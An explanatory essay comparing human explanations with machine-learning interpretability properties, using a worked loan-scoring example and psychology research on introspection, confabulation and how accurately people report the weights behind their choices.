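# Human Explanations as a Benchmark for Machine-Learning Explanations: Transparency, Parsimony, Decomposability and Monotonicity

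## What do the four properties mean, and who says people lack them?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until its outputs fit past examples, so nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. Lenders use such models to score applicants, courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many of these models have too many parameters for anyone to follow how a particular input led to a particular output, and they are usually called black boxes. Researchers have proposed various properties that would make a model interpretable, and transparency, parsimony, decomposability and monotonicity come up often.

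Mach explanations can be compared with those of the people who made these decisions before. A loan officer who turns someone down can usually give reasons, but computer scientists disagree about the value of such reasons. Some hold that people cannot really explain their decisions at all, and that anyone who demands explanations from machines is therefore asking for something people have never been able to give.

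### The claim that people cannot explain themselves

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, put this view to an audience at the University of New South Wales in Sydney in 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he drew on cognitive psychology to argue that asking people about a decision doesn't reveal the process behind it. They decide first and produce an explanation only when asked, and it "may not be the true explanation". Norvig expected machine learning to work the same way, with engineers training one system to reach an answer and another to generate an explanation of it. In *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, a reply to the article, Peng (2017) found Norvig's claim about people reasonable.

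Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told Wired in December 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on an explanation of how an AI system works. Swofford and Champod (2021) reproduce his answers in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Hinton said, "People can't explain how they work, for most of the things they do." In his example, a manager's hiring decision rests partly on things you can quantify and partly on gut feelings, and nobody knows how the gut feelings work. If you ask the manager to explain the decision, "you are forcing them to make up a story". A neural network that detects pedestrians is also hard to explain, because its knowledge is stored in a billion learned numbers. He argued that if simple rules for spotting a pedestrian existed, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.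 Hinton wanted regulators to judge AI systems by their performance, by running experiments to check for bias and counting accidents.

Hinton's claim is stronger than Norvig's. Norvig said that an explanation may be false, and a modest number of well-documented false explanations would be enough to support him. Hinton said that people can only invent explanations for most of what they do, which would require most explanations to be false. Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge called Hinton's position dangerous, but in the reply that Swofford and Champod quote, she objects to a scientist setting himself apart from social policy and does not address his claim about people.

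Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, also calls people "black boxes" and cites experiments in which split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, make up reasons after the fact. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the brain a black box too. It says medicine has lived with black-box decisions for millennia, but adds that one can at least talk to a doctor.

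Hinton's phrase "how they work" is ambiguous. If it means the workings of the brain, he is plainly right, but it is unclear how much follows. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, argues that explaining cannot require knowledge of the neural network in one's head, because people have explained and justified their actions for a very long time without it. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) grants that people cannot sample the activity of their own neurons, that their memories are imperfect and that much of what they do is unconscious. It still offers the example of an employee who came late because the bus was cancelled, an explanation that no discovery about neurons is likely to overturn. Hinton's hiring manager is a harder case because the stated reasons may have had nothing to do with the choice.

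### Lipton's reply and his concession

Lipton (2017), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, answered this line of argument a year before Hinton's interview. He complained in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a short position paper for a symposium on interpretable machine learning, that both supporters and critics of the field argued without defining their terms. He named none of the critics, but described their reasoning that society trusts people with all its decisions although people are not interpretable, so it has no reason to require interpretability of the machines that replace them.

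Lipton used his own audience as a counterexample to the claim that people cannot explain their actions. Every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and describe the chain of events by which they expected the submission to lead to a trip to California. He argued that people explain their actions by drawing on a robust knowledge of how society and the physical world work, and that this is some, though not all, of what people mean by an explanation. He added that it would be hard to find anyone who makes the claim and "actually lives by this logic" by never asking another person for a reason.

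The conference example is good but easy, because submitting a paper takes weeks of planning and the speaker had the expected chain of events in mind before acting. Hinton picked a judgement that involves a lot of gut feeling, so both men could be right about their own example. The remark about how people live is weaker support. It shows only that everyone finds it worthwhile to ask for reasons, and a person might ask for many purposes besides learning what caused a decision.

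Lipton then conceded that people can explain their actions but are "neither transparent, parsimonious (in parameters), decomposable, nor monotonic". He also wrote that they may lie and that their explanations may not fully explain their decisions. He offered no evidence for any of the four claims in the quotation. Four of his five references are on law and policy, the fifth is an earlier paper of his own, and none is a study of human judgement.

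In that earlier paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) ended a discussion of several kinds of transparency in models by remarking that "humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency", again without a citation. The later version in *Communications of the ACM*, which has the same title, repeats the remark unchanged. Lipton held in 2016 that if people are interpretable at all, it is only through post-hoc explanations, which are given after a decision and need not describe the process behind it. He added that, for all anyone knows, people may decide by one process and explain by another.

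Lipton allows that an explanation may be separate from the process it explains. Norvig asserted roughly the same thing as a finding, so the two are closer than the tone of the 2017 paper suggests. But Lipton rejects the conclusion that people therefore cannot give explanations.

Lipton also thought that people and simple models fall short on different kinds of interpretability. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lipton considered it interpretable if the word means simple, maybe interpretable if it means giving verbal explanations (somebody could attach a post-hoc technique), and "decidedly not" if it means saying what dynamics in the world the model depends on. He called the answers for a human decision-maker "nearly opposite".

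### The properties, on a small example

Suppose a bank decides on small loans by this rule, and lends at a score of 5 or more:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in job

An applicant who earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has spent two years in her job scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, and the bank approves. With two missed payments she would score 8 − 6 + 2 = 4, and the bank would refuse. The rule is an additive model, which means its output is the sum of a separate contribution from each input.

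Transparency is the degree to which someone can understand a decision-maker's mechanism. Lipton divides it into levels, which concern the whole mechanism, its parts and how the decision-maker learned.

Lipton calls a whole model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The loan rule needs three multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, so anyone with a pencil can do it. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of opinion, but human patience is limited, and Lipton concludes that no type of model is simulatable by nature. A linear model with a huge number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large model can take little effort to work through. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of questions, may have a vast number of branches,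 but any single case passes through only a few.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. If the bank had fitted its three weights to old loans by a standard linear method, a statistician could prove that the training reaches a single best solution (so long as no input duplicates the others). Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked any such guarantee. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* makes a similar distinction, using Anders Søgaard's terms. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. The loan rule could have training opacity without inference opacity. If a committee had picked the weights decades ago and kept no records, every decision would be easy to follow, but nobody would know how the weights were chosen.

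Decomposability requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning of its own. In the loan rule, another 10,000 of income adds two points, and one missed payment takes away as many points as three years in the job add. Lipton points out that this requirement disqualifies models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. If the bank replaced "missed payments" with a statistical blend of forty account figures, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what the weight of −3 meant. He also warns against trusting the meanings too much. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

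Parsimony means having few parts, so one has to specify which parts are being counted. Lipton specifies parsimony "in parameters". *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) uses the word sparsity for the number of terms in a model, and justifies preferring few terms by citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. It also notes that a model with too few terms may oversimplify a complicated problem. The loan rule has four parameters (three weights and the cut-off) and uses three factors, while the bank's letter to a refused applicant might give a single reason, too many missed payments. These counts can differ a great deal in a person, who may have an enormous number of neural connections, attend to a handful of factors and mention two.

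Monotonicity means that raising one input, with the others fixed, never moves the output opposite to the expected direction. If more of an input x should help, then f(x′, z) ≥ f(x, z) whenever x′ > x, where f is the score and z stands for all the other inputs. The signs of the weights guarantee this for the loan rule, so more income never lowers the score and another missed payment never raises it. A monotonic rule can still give an applicant with a higher income a lower score if her other inputs differ. For example, an applicant on 50,000 with three missed payments and two years in her job scores 3, while the applicant on 40,000 scored 7.

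Someone has to decide which direction is "expected." *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* describes monotonicity constraints as a way to make a model agree with experts in the field, and cites Rüping's warning that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. So monotonicity to some extent measures whether a model is familiar, which is different from whether people understand it.

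Some of the four properties are related. Decomposability is one of Lipton's levels of transparency, so his 2017 list effectively includes it twice. Parsimony helps with simulatability, because a person can only step through a mechanism that has few steps. Monotonicity is less connected to the others, because a model with millions of parameters can be monotonic and still be a black box in every other respect.

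Lipton's four properties are not a standard list. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because the notion depends on the field of use. She says an interpretable model usually obeys some constraint on its form that makes it useful to someone or reflects knowledge of the domain. Her examples are monotonicity, causality, additivity, structural constraints on how the data arise, and physical constraints. Sparsity is often useful for data in tables and less so elsewhere. She describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables act together to models with a light constraint, such as an output that must rise with one of the inputs. Her list includes causality, which Lipton's does not. The loan rule may well fail that test, because its formula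 doesn't establish that a longer time in a job makes people repay.

The rule has all four of Lipton's properties, but it contains nothing about what a loan is. If its inputs were renamed sunshine, frosts and weeks since sowing, the same arithmetic could be used to decide when to harvest. Lipton asked how software that does not know what a loan is can decide who qualifies for one. He answered that if people want the decision-maker to understand lending, no interpretation technique can make a supervised model (one that learns to match inputs to known outputs) meet that requirement. His question was about systems that turn a row of figures into a score, not present-day language models, which can define a loan on request.

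Now suppose the bank gives the first application to a loan officer, who approves it and explains why. The income comfortably covers the repayments, and two years in one job suggests that the income will last. The applicant missed the payment in the month she moved house, and paid it within two weeks. The officer adds that she would have refused the loan if there had been a second missed payment, because she would have suspected that the applicant was already short of money.

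The officer reaches the same decisions as the rule in both versions of the case, but her account also covers what the rule leaves out, including what repayment depends on, why a payment might be missed, and what a second missed payment would indicate. This illustrates Lipton's "nearly opposite". The qualifier "nearly" is apt because the rule gives a refused applicant more precise information than the officer does. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that such an applicant may want reasons in order to strengthen the next application or to contest a false premise, and the rule serves both purposes rather well. An applicant with a score of 4 can work out that one more year in the job, or another 5,000 of income, would bring her to 5, and if the second missed payment was the bank's own error, she can see exactly how correcting it would change her score.

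### Mechanism, pattern and explanation

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish between the mechanism that produces a decision, the pattern that many decisions form, and the explanation someone gives for them.

The loan rule can illustrate how different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of decisions. The bank could replace its formula with a printed table that has one entry for every combination of income (1 to 10, in whole tens of thousands), missed payments (0 to 5) and years in job (0 to 20). The table would have 10 × 6 × 21 = 1,260 entries, each marked "approve" or "refuse" according to the formula. The decisions for these applicants would be identical, and so exactly as monotonic as before, but the mechanism would no longer be parsimonious in parameters. A clerk could still look up any one case in seconds, but could not take in the whole table.

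Rudin gives a real case in which people inferred a mechanism from a pattern. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may well not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Two models can make the same predictions in almost every case while using different inputs. She would like people to call such approximations summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

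In remarks that Computerworld reported, Norvig gave the example of a lender, human or machine, that refuses a loan and cites a lack of collateral. That might be the right explanation, or the lender might have disliked the applicant's skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Someone who examines many decisions may find a bias that no single decision reveals. Norvig concluded that explanations are good to have but that we also need to check outputs, which is close to Hinton's advice to judge by performance.

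In Lipton's sentence, transparency, decomposability and parsimony in parameters describe a mechanism, monotonicity describes a pattern, and "humans can explain actions" is about explanations. So there is no contradiction in saying that a person can give a short, sensible account of their decisions even though nobody can follow how their brain works, whether or not those decisions are monotonic. Hinton argues that because people cannot describe the mechanism, they make up their explanations. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because an explanation can be true even when the mechanism is opaque, as the cancelled bus example shows.

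That evidence would have to concern faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the bank trains a text generator on letters its officers once wrote, and the generator tells a refused applicant that her income is too irregular. The letter reads well, but the bank's rule has no input for irregularity. Jacovi and Goldberg say that plausibility dominates in this kind of generator and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Norvig foresaw the same arrangement. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge believes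 that it reflects how a model reached its prediction about a defendant.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful, so its usefulness doesn't measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings as a test, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

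They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. Rudin takes a stricter view. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, and that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, without any warning of when. For human explanations, the graded view seems more useful. The loan officer may correctly say that the missed payment influenced her decision but not mention that the applicant's accent did too.

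If her account were false, it would matter whether she knew it, because then it would be a lie. Psychologists use the word confabulation for a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that is false or has no basis in what caused it, and Hinton's "story" is presumably a confabulation. In the 2016 paper, Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions universities attribute to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He warns against building machines that, like people, offer misleading but plausible explanations.

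It is hard to tell which explanations are faithful even for software, where an engineer can inspect every parameter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks or models. The loan officer has no parameters to inspect, so an experimenter has to change what she sees, watch whether her decisions change, and compare the result with the reasons she gives.

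## How accurately can people report why they made a choice?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reported a series of such experiments, including one that psychologists and philosophers still argue about. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

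Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to sway people by changing how the clothes smelled. They also saw it in another study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns. They weren't sure why it happens, but guessed that shoppers are used to looking around and so hold off on the items they see first.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the relevant pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly anyone mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed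 that they had probably had an effect. But these answers didn't match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

People also named causes that had made no difference. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a documentary. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one. An out-of-focus picture also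 had no effect on ratings, and most of the students who saw it correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson called this the only reasonably good accuracy they had found.

In the experiment closest to Hinton's hiring manager example, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was cold and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that these features had made them like him less and denying that their dislike had affected how they rated the features. A manager could likewise sincerely say that a candidate's mannerisms put him off when he already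 disliked her for some other reason.

### Theories of causes

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people consider how plausible it is that a given kind of cause would produce that kind of response, and their ideas of what is plausible come largely from their culture. For example, a man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, he has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a sensible answer and quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there, although this feels like introspection to him.

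Their main evidence is that outsiders gave the same answers as participants. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. No matter how the question was asked, participants in these experiments insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who had only heard a description of the experiments also said that bystanders would make no difference. Since both groups made the same mistake, they may well have been using the same theory of why people help.

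Nisbett tested this more precisely with Nancy Bellows. Their participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and reported how each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would influence their own judgements.

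For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the facts (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers' guesses were about equally inaccurate. Across all four judgements, the correlation between the participants' reports and the observers' guesses ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

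This led Nisbett and Wilson to propose a stricter test of awareness. A person who reports a cause correctly may only be applying a theory that happens to be right, so the test requires people's reports to be more accurate than those of observers who know the general situation. This is a sensible test of introspection, but an explanation can be faithful without passing it. If a loan officer says that the missed payment counted against an applicant, and it did, her explanation is accurate even if any other banker would have guessed the same.

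Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of their choices accurately when that cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. They also granted that people know their own plans, sensations and focus of attention better than any observer does. Lipton's conference speakers were describing a plan, so his example is compatible with the 1977 paper.

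### What the participants could have known

The stocking study has attracted most of the criticism. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that a participant cannot be expected to know about an effect visible only across groups. Even if position had no influence, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair, and a shopper who picked it could not tell from her single choice whether she would have done so anyway.

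In the detergent study, about 20 of every 100 students who had memorised a relevant word pair gave the target word, and about 10 of those 20 would have given it anyway. So when a student said he thought of Tide because his mother used it, there was a roughly even chance that the memorised words had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson similarly conceded that participants may often have been right to say that something else had mattered more.

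But most of the participants didn't say that they didn't know, though they could have. Virtually all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them, which they couldn't have known if they couldn't tell whether it had. Smith and Miller's objection therefore excuses their failure to name position much better than it excuses their denials. Some of the denials may also have been insincere, because, as Nisbett and Wilson admitted, people may have wanted to avoid looking foolish.

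Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, criticised how psychologists test for awareness. They wanted tests to be reliable and sensitive, to come as soon as possible after the behaviour, and to cover the information that guided it. Asking the shoppers about position may fail the last requirement. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the one before. If all four pairs are identical, she will choose the rightmost one, although she compared quality at every step. Position influenced her choice only through the way she compared the pairs. "I went by quality" would fairly describe what she did, but it would be a poor guide to the stockings, which did not differ in quality.

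*Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, an article in the journal Philosophy, goes further and argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case by confusing introspection on a decision process with introspection on the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs, hesitating and settling on one, without knowing what caused her to choose it. The article also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often restrict introspection to a person's present or only just past mental life. By that definition, asking someone about yesterday's decision doesn't test introspection.

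This may well be a good defence of introspection, but it is a much weaker defence of explanations. A refused loan applicant wants to know what caused the refusal, and she asks afterwards. If the loan officer has excellent access to the experience of deciding but not to the causes of the decision, the explanation she gets will be a guess.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that what people say while doing a task is better evidence than reasons a researcher asks for later. This is a serious problem for some of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. In one, insomniacs took a dummy pill after hearing that it would make them alert and restless. They reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, supposedly because they could blame the pill for their restlessness. When interviewed after the experiment, they credited an exam that had gone well or a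 quarrel that was easing, and said they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it. Nobody had recorded what they were thinking in bed. The stocking study is less vulnerable to this objection because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice.

People who think aloud can also miss the cause of what they do. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they had typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that he had pictured them and that the image might have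 helped, but denied that it was the process by which he solved the problem. If he had thought aloud, he would presumably have mentioned the monkeys and might have left out the swinging cord.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their experiments could not show that people can never report accurately. They wrote that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a decision or coaching them in introspection. They also chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. Their poor record at predicting what would influence people partly answers this objection. Most of the things they expected to have an effect had none, and many of the things they expected to make no difference did influence people.

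### Reasons for choices people did not make

The accuracy of people's explanations is harder to defend when they give reasons for a choice they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

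Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. When they missed a switch, people explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Those details cannot have caused the choice, so the explanations were confabulations, yet they sounded much like the ones people gave when there had been no switch. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

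The ordinary explanations could still be true, since someone shown the face she really chose can look at it again and see what attracted her. Forgetting may also explain part of the effect, because the faces were unfamiliar and little depended on the choice. But the experiment does show that we can't judge an explanation by how fluent or confident it sounds.

The split-brain patients Yampolskiy cites had a larger gap in what they knew, because their surgery left the half of the brain that controls speech unaware of what the other half saw. In a well-known 1970s case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed a picture of a chicken claw to the speaking half of the brain of a patient known as P.S. and a snow scene to the other half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the silent half controlled, chose a shovel. P.S. explained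 that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The experimenters knew why the patient had picked the shovel and knew that the speaking half of his brain had no access to the reason, so this is about as clear a case of confabulation as there is. It shows how readily someone can make up a plausible story when they don't have access to the real reason for a choice. But he lacked that access because of surgery, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack it.

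### Choosers and observers on a fairer test

In most of these experiments the researchers had hidden the cause, or picked one that few people would think of. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people on choices in which everything relevant was in plain view. They used a form of policy capturing, which means fitting a statistical model to a person's many judgements to estimate how much each cue, or piece of information, counted. (Researchers have since applied a similar method to language models.)

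Morris and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices each between two homes to rent. A table described the homes on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers ran this study with 237 people and then repeated it with 251 others, after exclusions. A third study, with 235 people, used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. After making their choices, participants in all three studies reported how much they had cared about each attribute and what method they had used.

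In the standard model, a person values each option with an additive formula like the bank's loan rule:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ to x₉ are the home's attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ to w₉ are the weights, which show how much the person cares about each attribute. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the model gives a probability of choosing home A over home B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

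A large k means the person nearly always takes the higher-value option, and a k near zero means the choices are almost random.

People often take shortcuts, and Morris and colleagues allowed for three. A person may decide on a single attribute, count all the attributes she cares about equally, or register only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Here is a made-up example with three attributes:

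| Attribute | Weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With full weighting, A gets 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.77 and B gets 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.80, so B wins narrowly. Someone who looks only at size also picks B. Someone who counts the attributes equally gets 2.2 for A and 1.7 for B, and picks A. Someone who keeps the weights but considers only which home is better on each attribute gives A 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and B 0.7, and picks B. These methods can usually be told apart from 100 varied choices, though not from a single one. Morris and colleagues tested their analysis on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

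Some of the shortcuts can occur together, so there are six possible methods, including full weighting. Only 40% of participants used full weighting. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

The reported weights were close to the fitted ones. The researchers correlated each participant's nine reported weights with the nine fitted weights, and the average correlation was 0.80 in the first home study, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 by naming it, which raised the averages. Without single-attribute participants, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for the home studies and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they had ignored explains only part of people's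 accuracy, because the averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when the researchers kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes.

People were worse at describing their method. Depending on the study, 35% to 47% of participants reported every part of it correctly, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The researchers found nothing that reliably predicted who would do well, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

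Morris and colleagues then ran a more demanding version of the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each of 421 observers followed one earlier participant through all 100 choices, clicked the same buttons and tried to work out the participant's weights and method. Observers were offered a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not been. Even so, the observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films (about 0.63 and 0.32, respectively). Choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to get the whole method right. In the Nisbett and Bellows study, by contrast, observers had matched the participants without seeing the file.

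The choosers' advantage might still come from something other than introspection. A woman may have known for years that she hates small homes, and repeated this when the researchers asked about her weights. To check for this, Nisbett and Wilson had recommended asking people for their weights before they see any cases, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. They did find that experience of choosing homes or films made no difference to accuracy, and that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. They accept that these findings don't settle where the advantage comes from, but its source doesn't affect whether the reports were faithful.

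The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists underestimated how accurately people would report their weights. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The group's average prediction for the method, 36% correct, was almost exactly right. So the experts were too pessimistic only about the weights, for which Nisbett and Wilson's paper and later studies had led them to expect low accuracy.

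The conditions favoured accurate reports, though. The table named every attribute, so participants did not have to identify the attributes themselves. The instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it, and the questions came straight after the last choice. A loan officer, by contrast, works from a file and a conversation, may not be attending to how she decides, and may have to explain her decision weeks later. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly. They also suspect that people are less accurate about social choices, where they may not know their own prejudices or may not want to admit them.

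The fitted weights also describe the pattern of someone's choices, not the mechanism behind them. The participants knew fairly well which attributes influenced their choices, but less well how they had combined those attributes. Morris and colleagues doubt that people have any access to the finer details of how the mind makes comparisons.

### Parents who choose schools

Earlier studies were less encouraging. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of research on people such as clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers assessing shares. Participants made their judgements, then said how much weight they had given each factor. All the studies that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that almost all of these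 studies also found some agreement. They attributed this to training, since a clinician can recite the rules she was taught without observing herself.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, also found only moderate accuracy. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. These stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at about 0.5 on average across four studies. A group of 202 parents of high-school-aged children did no better (0.54) than a mixed group of parents and non-parents (0.52).

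That is well below the 0.80 and 0.86 for rented homes, but the two teams measured different things. Morris and colleagues checked whether each person's nine reported weights matched their nine fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, checking whether those who gave it more weight than others also reported giving it more. Suppose everyone in a group gives graduation rate a weight of about 40% and parents' ratings about 5%, and everyone reports roughly that. Each person would do very well on the first measure, but the group could do badly on the second, which depends on whether someone at 42% reports a higher figure than someone at 38%.

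Even a person with perfect self-knowledge would not score 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of her weights. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated respondents who chose strictly by the weights that real participants had stated. These simulated respondents scored between 0.77 and 0.79 in the first three studies, well above the real participants. The gap may overstate how poorly people know their own weights, because the simulated respondents applied theirs with perfect consistency and real people do not. The stated and fitted weights pointed to different schools in 16 to 21% of choices.

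The fourth study added an overall grade for each school from an invented rating service. The grade carried an average weight of 12 to 17%, depending on the version of the experiment, but participants said it had counted for only 6 to 12%. They relied on the grade more than they realised or were willing to say. A loan officer who sees a credit score next to the applicant's details could easily underestimate the score's influence in the same way.

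### Which decisions people report well

People seem to report most accurately on factors that are explicit, that they attended to and that make sense as reasons, especially if they answer soon after choosing. They also report their plans well, and do fairly well when someone has taught them a rule. They are bad at reporting the influence of the order and position of the options, other people's presence, words they happened to see earlier, and a general liking or dislike that affects their other judgments. They are only moderately good at describing how they combined the factors, which is a separate question from how many factors they use.

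One decision can involve all of these. The loan officer is probably right that the missed payment counted against the applicant and that the steady job helped. She probably would not know if an outstanding previous applicant had made her stricter, or if this applicant's manner had made her judge the missed payment more harshly. Her explanation could be accurate in everything it includes and still omit something that changed the result. It therefore makes more sense to ask how well she can explain the effect of each factor than whether she can explain her decisions in general.

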